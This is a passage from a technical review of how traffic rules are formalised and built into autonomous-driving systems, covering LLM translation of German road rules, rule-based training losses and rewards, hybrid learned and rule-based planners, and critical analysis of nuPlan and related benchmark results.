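Experts need a lot of time to write such formulas and must revise them whenever the law changes. Researchers are therefore testing whether language models can translate legal rules into formulas. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used 20 rules from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. One rule lets properly stored cargo stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. Another allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases".

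The researchers asked GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to translate the rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. With 19 worked examples in the prompt, it translated 12 of the 20 rules correctly. When the researchers first rewrote the rules in simplified English, it got 11 right. Without any examples, it got 15 right when prompted to identify who must or must not do what, then describe the traffic scene, including unstated facts, before writing the code. With only 20 rules, a difference of three or four is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

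The remaining weaknesses concern the details that also make formalisation hard for people. The model wrote terms such as "safe distance" without a number. It tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition with no end. It handled many exceptions correctly but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. Zin and colleagues conclude that experts still need to check the results. Newer models may make fewer logical errors, but they cannot extract a threshold that the law does not contain.

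A car also has to identify which rules apply to its situation. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and uses a small language model to match each one to the relevant features from a list of 227 features of traffic scenes. Without special training, the model found 96% of the correct features, but only 19% of the features it selected were correct. For example, it often selected junctions for provisions that mentioned traffic lights but not junctions. Adding trained input for each feature raised the share of correct selections to 76%, while the model still found 95% of the correct features. The remaining errors could make a car follow a rule that does not apply or miss one that does.

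The same method then produces instructions for the car, such as slowing down in a work zone. The researchers measured its accuracy by comparing these instructions with ones written by people, partly by counting shared words. Counting shared words can hide serious errors, since "must overtake" scores 0.8 out of 1 against "must not overtake" on their simplest measure. They scored obligations and prohibitions separately, which may catch some of these errors. They also installed the system in a vehicle to monitor compliance during the drive.

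In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes what the car should do, and a separate program checks the proposal against formalised traffic rules, including the German safe-distance rule. The researchers chose this design because a language model may misinterpret rules it receives only as text in a prompt.

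## Building rules into training

Once a traffic rule is written as a formula, developers can use it to train a network as well as to check one. Knowledge-augmented learning combines training data with existing knowledge, such as traffic rules, the laws of motion or what usually stands on a pavement. It is most promising where recordings are scarce, because a rule about dark traffic signals can influence training even if no recording includes one.

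### Where knowledge enters a network

Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, surveyed the field for a German research project whose partners included DFKI, Bosch and Continental. Most of the methods in their survey change one of four things:

- The data. Developers add examples that contain the knowledge, as Waymo did with ChauffeurNet's artificial collisions.
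- The architecture. A network can output only acceleration and turning rate and leave the path to a fixed model of vehicle motion. It then cannot predict a car that slides sideways.
- The loss or reward. An off-road loss, for example, is the average distance from each predicted point to the nearest drivable one. If three points are on the road and a fourth is 2 m outside it, the loss is 0.5 m.
- The output. A separate step corrects the network's answer, for instance by replacing it with the nearest permitted one.

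A knowledge-based loss usually needs no label. For example, the off-road loss requires a map but no record of how a human drove there, so developers can also calculate it for generated scenes.

### A penalty in the imitation loss

The simplest method adds the cost of breaking rules to the imitation loss:

total loss = imitation loss + λ × Σ wᵢJᵢ

Jᵢ measures how badly the planned trajectory breaks rule i, wᵢ is that rule's importance relative to the others, and λ sets the weight of all the rules against the recorded driving. Suppose the recorded drivers pass parked cars at a distance of 0.6 m and a rule demands 1 m. If both parts of the loss are squared errors, the loss for a distance g below 1 m is (g − 0.6)² + λ(1 − g)², which is lowest at

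g = (0.6 + λ) / (1 + λ)

The network learns to keep 0.68 m with λ = 0.25, 0.80 m with λ = 1 and 0.92 m with λ = 4, but it never reaches the metre. Wörmann and colleagues describe a hard constraint as the limiting case in which λ is infinite.

*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applied such a penalty to a diffusion planner, a network that turns random noise into a trajectory in several steps. It further trained an existing planner with six rules, which cover collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, the car's physical limits, comfort and progress. The progress rule keeps the planner from satisfying the others by standing still.

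The penalty for a violation grows roughly with the square of its size. For collisions, the required gap in metres is 0.5 + 0.8c + c²/8, where c is the speed in m/s at which the car approaches the other road user. At 4 m/s this is 5.7 m. A trajectory that leaves 5.2 m has a penalty of about 1, and one that leaves 4.7 m has a penalty of about 4. The penalty discourages imminent collisions but not tailgating, because c is zero when two cars travel at the same speed, and the required gap is then only 0.5 m. In the RSS example, the required gap at 72 km/h was 43 m.

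The costs have different units, so Ye and colleagues divide each one by a running average of its size. They tested the planner in closed loop on difficult scenes from the nuPlan benchmark in which other cars react. Higher scores are better.

| Planner | Collision score | Progress | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.95 | 92.65 | 68.94 |
| Trained further, no rules | 88.42 | 90.44 | 69.20 |
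| Trained further, six rules | 92.10 | 90.07 | 70.62 |
| Six rules, costs not rescaled | 85.11 | 93.38 | 67.78 |

Further training without rules raised the collision score by 1.5 points, and the rules added another 3.7. The score increments fit a test of 272 scenes, so the gain from the rules amounts to about ten scenes. The paper lists a single random seed, so some of this gain could be luck. With the rules but without the rescaling, the planner did worse than with no rules. On val14, another standard set of scenes, the rules raised the collision score from 92.98 to 94.01, but the car made less progress and the total score fell from 82.70 to 81.37.

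Because the rules apply only during training, they don't slow the planner, which needed about 0.25 seconds per plan. When Ye and colleagues instead steered the original planner's trajectories away from collisions during planning, each plan took 0.57 seconds and the collision score was only 76.65. They tried just one version of this approach, for one rule.

A penalty can also make training less predictable. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports far fewer violations with a learned safety penalty, but results varied a lot during training because the penalty kept changing.

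### A reward based on the Highway Code

Reinforcement learning can use rules as a reward, which has the advantage that the rule need not be a smooth formula. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, turned parts of the British Highway Code into three checks, for a safe speed, a safe following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Their policy is a small vision-language model that outputs throttle and steering. After ordinary imitation learning, they trained it as follows:

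1. For each camera image, draw four candidate actions close to the policy's own choice.
2. Use a simple model of vehicle motion to calculate where each action would take the car.
3. Give each applicable rule a score of +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if not. Average the scores and add a bonus of 0.05 times the share of rules satisfied.
4. Subtract the squared difference between the action and the expert's.
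5. Make the actions with above-average rewards more likely.

The rules outweigh the demonstrations in nearly every conflict. Suppose two rules apply. An action that copies the expert but breaks one rule gets a reward of 0 + 0.025 = 0.025. An action that satisfies both gets 1.05, minus a penalty for differing from the expert. If the expert had the throttle fully open and this action closes it, the penalty is 1, which still leaves a higher reward of 0.05.

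The table shows the results on about 3,600 images from the CARLA simulator. Each rule's score ranges from −1 (the policy always breaks it) to +1 (the policy never breaks it).

| | Imitation only | With rule reward |
|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The policy trained by imitation never slowed down when it had to give way, while the best version trained with the reward always did. However, the imitation policy was a weak starting point, with its throttle off by 47% on average. That error fell to 19% after the second stage, which also trained the policy on the expert's actions, so some of the improvement may not be due to the rules.

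Retraining with one rule left out is a cleaner test. Leaving out the give-way rule raised violations of it from zero to 6.1%. Violations of that rule also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule, perhaps because all three rules reward slowing down. These results fit poorly with Dagda and colleagues' conclusion that each rule mainly affects the behaviour it covers.

Following distance hardly improved. By one of the paper's measures, the policy still broke that rule in about 6% of cases, and a score of 0.80 corresponds to 10%. The right gap depends on what the car in front does next, which a check of a single moment captures poorly. The ±1 score also treats a gap 10 cm too short the same as one 10 m too short. The robustness value would distinguish them. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses this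 value as the reward for a network that warns a motion planner of violations beyond its planning horizon.

Training and testing used the same checks, which relied on a second vision-language model to describe the scene. If that model overlooks a pedestrian, the rule on giving way is not applied and the policy is not penalized for driving on. The model may also have mistaken wet roads for ice. Compliance with the speed rule on "icy" roads rose from 44% to 100%, but the paper mentions only clear and rainy weather in its simulated data. The whole test was also offline, so the policy never controlled a vehicle.

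### Learning to predict an evaluator's scores

Many rule-based evaluators need the exact position of every road user, which a simulator knows and a car does not. *Hydra-MDP*, the winning entry in a 2024 planning competition, gets round this by training a network to predict the evaluator's verdict from sensor data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, proceeded in four steps:

1. Sort 700,000 recorded four-second trajectories into 8,192 groups and keep one typical trajectory for each.
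2. For every training scene, simulate all 8,192 trajectories and have the evaluator score each one for collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress.
3. Train a network that receives only camera and lidar data to predict all these scores, and also how close each trajectory is to the human's.
4. On the road, combine the predictions and follow the best trajectory.

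If the evaluator's score is Ŝ and the network's prediction is S, the loss in step 3 is

−Ŝ log S − (1 − Ŝ) log(1 − S)

For a trajectory that ends in a collision, Ŝ is 0. A network that gives it a 90% chance of being safe has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it a 10% chance has a loss of 0.1. One recorded human drive can therefore train the network on 8,192 possible trajectories, including thousands that a sensible driver would not attempt.

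Step 4 adds up the logarithms of the predictions, each with its own weight. Take only two of them, closeness to the human with a weight of 0.05 and freedom from collisions with a weight of 0.5. Trajectory A has predictions of 0.2 and 0.6, and trajectory B has 0.01 and 0.95. The costs are

A: −0.05 ln 0.2 − 0.5 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.34

B: −0.05 ln 0.01 − 0.5 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.26

The car follows B, although B is much less like human driving than A. With equal weights, the car would follow A. Li and colleagues found their weights by trying many combinations, and the best ones gave imitation the least influence.

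| Training | Staying on the drivable area | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| With the evaluator's separate scores | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| Same, with tuned weights | 96.1 | 85.7 |
| Same, with a finer measure of progress | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| With the evaluator's total score only | 88.9 | 80.2 |

Learning the separate scores added 2.1 points, and tuning the weights added more than that. Learning only the total score worked less well than plain imitation. Checking the imitation planner's choices against the objects it had detected raised its score by just 0.2 points, from 79.7 to 79.9, in a version with 4,096 trajectories.

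These results come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates four seconds during which other road users do not react. Its total score combines measures that the network learned to predict, so a high score shows how well the network learned the benchmark's rules but is weaker evidence of how well it drives in ways the benchmark does not measure. The follow-up paper, *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), confirmed this problem, reporting that planned trajectories broke traffic rules, strayed from the middle of the lane and sometimes veered left in one plan and right in the next. *Hydra-MDP++* added scores for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between plans, and reached 91.0% on NAVSIM with a larger image network. *CRAFT* (2026) lists several later planners that also select trajectories by scoring them, including DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2.

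The traffic-light score in *Hydra-MDP++* is 0 if the car drives over a pedestrian crossing on red within four seconds, and 1 otherwise. When the signals are off, every trajectory therefore scores 1, including one that drives straight through at 50 km/h.

### Plants don't walk on the street

Knowledge can also correct a network's perception. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street* gives the example of an object with a zebra crossing beneath it and a traffic sign nearby, which is very probably a person but could be a dog or an obstacle at roadworks. Ordinary logic can't express "very probably", so researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS and Volkswagen used probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1 and each rule has a weight.

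Adilova, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, give the full list of rules. One of them, with a weight of 0.899, is

near a traffic signal AND on the road ⇒ pedestrian

Suppose one object is certainly a traffic signal (truth value 1), an unknown object is close to it (0.9), and the unknown object appears to stand on the road (0.8). Adding these three values and subtracting 2 gives 0.7, so the rule is satisfied if "pedestrian" has a truth value of at least 0.7. If the network gives "pedestrian" only 0.2 because the image is snow-covered, the shortfall is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.899 × 0.5² ≈ 0.22. If the network's own score counted as another rule of equal weight, the best compromise would be 0.45. The actual calculation weighs all the rules at once and makes the values for pedestrian, traffic sign and traffic signal add up to 1.

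People wrote the rules, but the weights were learned from labelled images. This also exposed bad rules, such as "An object near a traffic sign is a pedestrian", which ended up with a weight of 0.00014.

The researchers then added artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow to test images. The network's scores dropped sharply as the images got worse, while the scores from the rules barely changed, and the combination did better than the network alone. But the outlines of the objects came from the correct labels, which the artificial snow did not affect and which a car would not have. The test also included only 20 pedestrians, compared with about 2,000 traffic signs. Snow and brightness even increased the rules' confidence about traffic signs, because many signs contain white, as did the altered images. The study shows that the method can work once the objects have been found, but finding them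 may be the harder part in heavy snow.

### Rules that hold only on average

Training lowers the average loss, so a network can regularly break a rule in rare situations with little effect on that average. If a rule applies in one training scene in 10,000 and the penalty for breaking it is 10, always breaking it adds only 0.001 to the average loss. If obeying the rule raised the average imitation loss by 0.002, training would favour breaking it. A larger weight on the penalty helps with this, but not with situations missing from the training data.

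Wörmann and colleagues also note that if a network never breaks a complicated rule during training, the penalty is always zero and the network learns nothing from the rule. For example, a network can't break the rule for dark junctions during training if its training data contains none. Developers can search for inputs on which the network breaks a rule and train on those, but the search has to include the right kind of input.

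A learned rule is also no more reliable on unfamiliar inputs than the rest of the network. *Hydra-MDP* predicts whether a trajectory is free of collisions from the same sensor data it uses for everything else, and that prediction can be wrong with high confidence when the obstacle is, for example, an overturned lorry. The original formula would still give the right answer there if the distance were measured correctly.

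### Constraints that always hold

One reply is to build the network so that it cannot break the rule. To respect a speed limit, the last layer can calculate

speed = limit × 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

where a is the network's unrestricted output. With a limit of 50 km/h, a = 3 gives 47.6 km/h and a = 10 gives 49.998 km/h. No input, however strange, produces more than 50. The price is that learning almost stops near the limit, because large changes in a barely change the speed.

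Most rules are not this simple, and for those a layer can search for the permitted action closest to the one the network proposes. If the network proposes holding its speed but the following distance requires braking at 4 m/s² or more, the layer outputs braking at exactly 4 m/s². OptNet, one of the methods in the survey, solves such a problem inside the network and calculates how the solution changes with the network's weights, so that training can take the correction into account. According to the OptNet paper, these layers need a lot of computation.

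Constraints can also conflict. If another rule limits braking to 3 m/s² to protect the car behind, no action satisfies both rules, so the calculation has no solution even though the car must still act. Wörmann and colleagues report that incompatible constraints also make training numerically unstable. Many of the methods also assume that any mixture of two permitted actions is permitted. This assumption fails when a car may pass an obstacle on either side.

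Like any other traffic rule, a hard constraint cannot make up for a perception error, such as reading a 30 km/h sign as 50. It also removes the flexibility of a weight. In the rulebook example, the car crossed a double solid line to avoid a collision. If the architecture made crossing the line impossible, the car would stay in its lane and crash, unless someone had written the exception into the constraint.

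## Combining learned and rule-based planners

A vehicle can also apply rules while driving, after a neural network has proposed an action. A hybrid planner combines a learned component with hand-written rules or formulas, in the hope that each part makes up for the other's weaknesses. A learned planner may drift off the road in a situation that was rare in its training data, while a rule-based planner may wait indefinitely behind a parked van because it has no rule for passing it.

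### Propose, simulate, score

Many hybrid planners repeat the same four steps several times a second:

1. Propose several trajectories for the next few seconds. They can come from a formula, a neural network or both.
2. Simulate each one briefly, using a model of the car's motion and a forecast of where the other road users will be.
3. Score the results for collisions, progress, comfort and compliance with rules.
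4. Follow the best trajectory until the next round, or brake if none is acceptable.

The score usually has the form

score = (product of safety terms) × (weighted average of quality terms)

A safety term is 0 if, for example, the car would hit someone, so no amount of progress can make up for a collision. For the quality terms, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, use weights of 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. Suppose a van is parked in the lane ahead. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

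| Proposal | Safety | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane and speed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Pass 1 m to the left | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The car passes the van. If the forecast put a cyclist in the gap, the safety term for passing would be 0 and the car would stop. But the scorer can choose only among the proposals it receives, so if passing were not one of them, the car would stop even on an empty road.

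### PDM-Closed and the nuPlan challenge

The pattern became popular through a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds. Other road users replay their recorded movements, but in the reactive version the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry, built around a purely rule-based planner called PDM-Closed.

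PDM-Closed finds a route on the map and follows the centre line of its lanes. It predicts that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model to make 15 proposals, which combine five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit) with three paths (the centre line and 1 m to either side). It simulates four seconds of each proposal and selects the one with the highest score. If the selected proposal leads to a collision within the first two simulated seconds, PDM-Closed makes an emergency stop.

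The competition also had an open-loop part with an eight-second horizon. PDM-Closed did badly at this, so Dauner and colleagues added a small neural network that shifts the later points of the plan:

position(t) = PDM-Closed position(t) + offset(t), where offset(t) = 0 for t ≤ 2 s

The table shows scores out of 100 on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes.

| Planner | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, replayed | Open loop |
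|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score although it receives only the centre line and the car's own motion, and nothing about other road users. Changing one parameter can move open-loop and closed-loop scores in opposite directions. Lowering the maximum acceleration of the Intelligent Driver Model from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and cut its reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54.

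The result showed that, in 2023, simple rule-based planning worked better in ordinary simulated traffic than the learned planners in the comparison. It provides little evidence about the value of combining rules with learning, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan. The network therefore improved the prediction of human driving without affecting how the car drove.

PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) added obstacles, jaywalkers and new destinations to nuPlan scenes to make interPlan, a harder benchmark of 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types. PDM-Closed scored 42, still the best of the existing planners they tested. It scored zero at accident sites, where it stopped behind the crashed cars. In the 30 scenes that required a lane change, it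 scored 62 without ever reaching the right lane, because driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane earns most of the points.

Hallgarten and colleagues had a language model choose the behaviour, such as changing lanes, and a rule-based planner carry it out. The combination set a new best score on the interPlan benchmark.

### Rules that choose among learned proposals

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to choose the final trajectory. Its rule-based planner, RAD, extends PDM-Closed by searching for a route at every step rather than only at the start. It also considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic, and adds typical manoeuvres from recorded drives to the proposed trajectories. RAD gives better scores to trajectories that end nearer the destination. When the road is blocked, it reduces the penalties for driving against traffic or leaving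 the drivable area.

LAD, the learned planner, is a small language model that receives the map and the positions of other road users and outputs a trajectory. It takes 43 milliseconds, or 102 if it first writes a short description of what the car is doing. The combined planner adds LAD's trajectory and shifted copies of it to the list of proposals, then uses the rules to choose one. Test14-Hard in the table is a set of nuPlan scenes in which PDM-Closed does badly.

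| Planner | Val14 | Test14-Hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 75.19 | 42 |
| RAD (rules) | 92.31 | 80.53 | 72 |
| LAD (learned) | 78.40 | 70.77 | 40 |
| RAD-LAD | 92.35 | 81.36 | 74 |

Better rules account for 30 of the 32 points that separate RAD-LAD from PDM-Closed on interPlan. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the language model helps most in such interactive scenes, but the remaining two points amount to fewer than two scenes out of 80. The evidence better supports their broader conclusion that many scenes researchers had labelled hard were hard only for a planner that could not change lanes.

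Rules help learned planners much more than LAD helped RAD. For example, Diffusion Planner scores 82.80 on Val14 alone and 92.90 with rule-based refinement. The score of FlowDrive, a similar planner, rises from 85.37 to 92.96, although the higher-scoring version also generates more varied manoeuvres.

### An optimiser that refines the plan

Selection fails if every proposal is poor. An optimiser can instead change the learned trajectory. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, did this for VAD, an end-to-end network from 2023, without retraining it:

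1. VAD produces a three-second trajectory and forecasts for the other road users.
2. The optimiser starts from at least eight different guesses, such as following VAD's plan, braking or moving sideways, and adjusts each to lower its cost. The cost rises with distance from VAD's path and with closeness to other road users or the road edge, and falls with progress.
3. A separate check draws a box around the car and around each road user, and discards any candidate whose gap falls below 5 cm.
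4. The car follows the cheapest remaining candidate, or the centre line of its route if none remains.

An added radar also limits the car's speed independently of VAD's forecasts. When the car is approaching an object, it must be able to stop 2 m short of it, assuming a 0.4 s delay followed by braking at 4 m/s². If the object is 20 m away, the highest permitted speed v satisfies 0.4v + v²/8 = 18, which gives 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h.

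The method was tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator that the car has to drive using its own sensors. The driving score falls if the car collides, gets stuck or fails to finish a route.

| | VAD | VAD with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.26 | 55.89 |
| Average share of route completed | 55.69% | 71.51% |
| Successful routes | 46 | 63 |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
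| Collisions per kilometre | 8.19 | 5.62 |

The gain in driving score is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 17.2 points). Part of it comes from getting the car to move. On one route, VAD stood at the start until time ran out, while the refined version finished. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for progress in a test on 36 routes, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the car finished 15 routes instead of 22. Removing the box check instead raised collisions from 10 to 17, and removing the radar and its braking rules raised them to 16. The comparison with plain VAD therefore partly measures the benefit of adding radar.

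The box check uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. Hu and colleagues also tried checking every forecast with a probability of at least 10%. This stricter check takes more account of uncertainty, but it raised the share of moments with no acceptable candidate plan from 11.2% to 22.6%.

The method is not yet fast enough for a real car. VAD takes 132 milliseconds per step and the refinement adds another 100. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.2 m in that combined time, whereas the simulator pauses until the result is ready. Hu and colleagues also reported higher driving scores and fewer collisions when they applied the refinement to two other learned planners, but they tested each on only 11 routes.

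### Switching between planners

Another option is to run two complete planners and decide at each moment which one drives. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* pairs PDM-Closed with a policy trained by self-play using PPO, a reinforcement learning method. PDM-Closed drives as long as at least one of its 15 proposals scores above zero. If every proposal leads to a collision, leaves the road or makes no progress, the system simulates the PPO policy's most promising actions for one second and takes the best.

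The accompanying benchmark uses 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's recordings and 1,000 with a lot of interaction. The other cars follow one of eight traffic models, including the Intelligent Driver Model, replayed recordings, and trained policies with aggressive or cautious styles. The table shows the scores for two of these models.

| Planner | Interactive, Intelligent Driver Model | Interactive, aggressive | Random, Intelligent Driver Model | Random, aggressive |
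|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 34.0 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| PPO | 46.7 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| PDM+PPO | 48.5 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 72.0 |

The combination did best in 15 of the 16 pairings of scene set and traffic model. The exception was interactive traffic made up of copies of the PPO policy, where the policy alone scored 0.2 points higher. On the older benchmarks, the combination barely improved on PDM-Closed, scoring 92.49 against 92.13 on Val14 and 43.24 against 41.68 on interPlan.

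The switching rule may hand control to the more assertive planner when the car is right to wait, because waiting makes no progress and all the car's proposals may then score zero. The benchmark would not reveal this weakness at traffic signals or stop signs because its simulator does not yet include them.

*Mosaic* chooses between a learned and a rule-based planner at every step. The rule-based planner is PDM-Closed, and the learned one is FlowDrive\*, the version of FlowDrive that already includes some rule-based selection. A shared check rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds. The system then scores the remaining trajectories and follows the better one. If the check rejects both, the system brakes at 8 m/s². An engineer can look up afterwards which planner was driving and why the system rejected the other.

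Le Large and colleagues tested the parts separately on Val14 with reactive traffic. The table counts only collisions that were the automated car's fault under nuPlan's criteria.

| Configuration | Score | Collisions | Scenes with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, original | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
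| FlowDrive\* with the shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| *Mosaic* (both planners and check) | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The check and the harder braking reduced collisions from 25 to 16. Both planners originally had a similar check, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard. Adding a second planner raised the score and reduced the number of failed scenes, but it did not reduce collisions further.

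Two planners provide less redundancy than they would if their failures were independent. PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive\* in 0.37%, so independent failures would coincide in about 0.0017% of steps. Both planners failed together in 0.12% of steps, roughly 70 times as often. Some situations are difficult for any planner, and the check applies the same forecast of constant speed and direction to both.

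On interPlan, *Mosaic* scored 54.10, compared with 44.05 for FlowDrive\* and 42.68 for PDM-Closed. More than half of the gain over FlowDrive\* comes from lane changes in medium and dense traffic, where *Mosaic* scored 62 and 63. PDM-Closed gets a similar score for staying in the wrong lane, so *Mosaic* may have learned nothing new about merging and simply picked the planner that stays in its lane. Its results at accident sites are more impressive, because it averaged 29.8 where both planners scored zero on their own. To reach that average, it must have got past the crashed cars in at least three of the ten scenes.

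### Textbook planners on learned perception

A developer can also keep a network's perception and replace its planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) does this with UniAD, a 2023 end-to-end model that outputs detected objects, forecasts and drivable areas as well as a trajectory. Each of the sixteen replacement planners combines one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of choosing the car's motion along it. All of them receive UniAD's output, including its errors, and have no detailed map.

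The test used HUGSIM, which renders realistic camera images from reconstructed drives and inserts extra cars. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners did better and the other seven did worse. The best, which searches for a path of arcs that the car can drive and then optimises the motion, scored 41.8. Picking the best of sixteen after the test slightly exaggerates the gain, but the standard error was only 1.4 points, a second planner beat UniAD's by 9.0 points, and Look had not tuned any of the sixteen on HUGSIM.

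UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have prevented the crash. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot show whether perception or planning was at fault. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner hit no car but did not finish. Running the planners with the true positions of all cars would help separate the two causes, but Look leaves this to future work.

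The gain was largest with stationary cars (from 26.6 to 45.4) and oncoming ones (from 12.5 to 30.3). Against cars that steered towards the automated vehicle, the textbook planner did no better, scoring 12.9 to the 13.9 of UniAD's planner. UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn, and a planner that relies on a wrong forecast will rate a dangerous trajectory as safe. In some of these runs, the vehicle avoided a collision under UniAD's planner only because it was driving faster and had already passed.

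HUGSIM does not penalise driving on the wrong side of the road, which may have helped planners that search freely for a path. nuPlan does penalise it. The planner that scored best on HUGSIM got 81.6 on nuPlan's Val14 with replayed traffic, while a simpler planner that followed the mapped route got 90.0.

### Comparison with purely learned planners

The table collects the closed-loop results on nuPlan and interPlan with reactive traffic. CaRL is a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

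| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Learned, self-play | 93.8 | – |
| CaRL | Learned, reinforcement | 90.6 | – |
| FlowDrive | Learned, imitation | 85.4 | 37 |
| LAD | Learned, imitation | 78.4 | 40 |
| RAD | Rules | 92.3 | 72 |
| PDM+PPO | Hybrid | 92.5 | 43 |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | 92.4 | 74 |
| *Mosaic* | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54 |

*Mosaic* leads GIGAFLOW on Val14 by 0.4 points, or about four scenes in 1,118. GIGAFLOW reached its score without training on any nuPlan recordings. The two learned planners that come close to the hybrids were both trained with a reward, which already contains some of the rules that a hybrid applies while driving. Planners trained by imitation are further behind. On interPlan, the hybrids' advantage depends mostly on how good their rules are, since RAD alone beats every hybrid except the one that includes it.

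With camera images as input, newer learned planners have overtaken textbook ones. On the same HUGSIM scenarios, the learned model WA-JEPA scored 44.9, compared with 41.8 for the best textbook planner. Another learned model, TerraTransfer++, scored 54.7 on a different version of the benchmark, so its score is only roughly comparable. However, WA-JEPA has its own perception, while the textbook planner used perception from UniAD, a 2023 model. Nobody has yet tested the textbook planner with a newer model's perception.

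### What the benchmarks measure

nuPlan and interPlan give the planner the correct position of every road user and a detailed map. A planner therefore never has to deal with an overlooked pedestrian, and a high score shows only how well it drives when perception works. On Bench2Drive and HUGSIM, perception can fail, and the results are much worse. Even with refinement, VAD succeeded on only 29% of routes.

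Hybrid planners may also have an advantage because they choose trajectories by nearly the same formula that the benchmark uses to grade them. Dauner and colleagues say that PDM-Closed's scoring function "closely resembles" nuPlan's. PDM+PPO uses its benchmark's own formula to choose among the PPO policy's actions, a step the policy lacks when it drives alone. A planner can do well without copying the formula. Look's best planner on nuPlan uses its own costs and scored 90.4 on Val14 with reactive traffic, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. But a planner that copies the formula can neglect whatever the formula leaves out, as *Hydra-MDP* did.

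Among the best planners, scores partly reflect faults in the benchmark. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 scenes from Val14 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the simulation started the car in an impossible position or made an object suddenly appear in front of it, and in eight, simulated drivers did something unrealistic, such as running a red light. Le Large and colleagues likewise blame the benchmark for 12 of *Mosaic*'s 16 remaining collisions. Scores also depend on the controller, the program that turns a plan into steering and braking. Replacing nuPlan's standard controller raised LAD's score from 78.40 to 82.47, a larger difference than the gap between most of the leading planners.

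Comparisons with human driving on this scale are also misleading. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, the recorded human drives scored 94 when other road users replayed their recorded movements, but only 80 when the other cars reacted, because a recording cannot adapt to changed traffic. PDM-Closed's score of 92 in reactive traffic therefore does not show that it drives better than the humans did.

Val14 contains less than five hours of driving, far too little to estimate how often a planner would crash on real roads. These planners would also rate some unsafe situations as safe, even with perfect perception. Suppose a driver has stopped at the junction with dark signals and is about to set off. PDM-Closed and *Mosaic*'s check both forecast that a stationary car will stay still, so both give a good score to driving across in front of it. The nuPlan score has no term for right of way, so the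 automated car would lose points only if the other driver failed to brake.

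## Independent checks, safe stops and remote help

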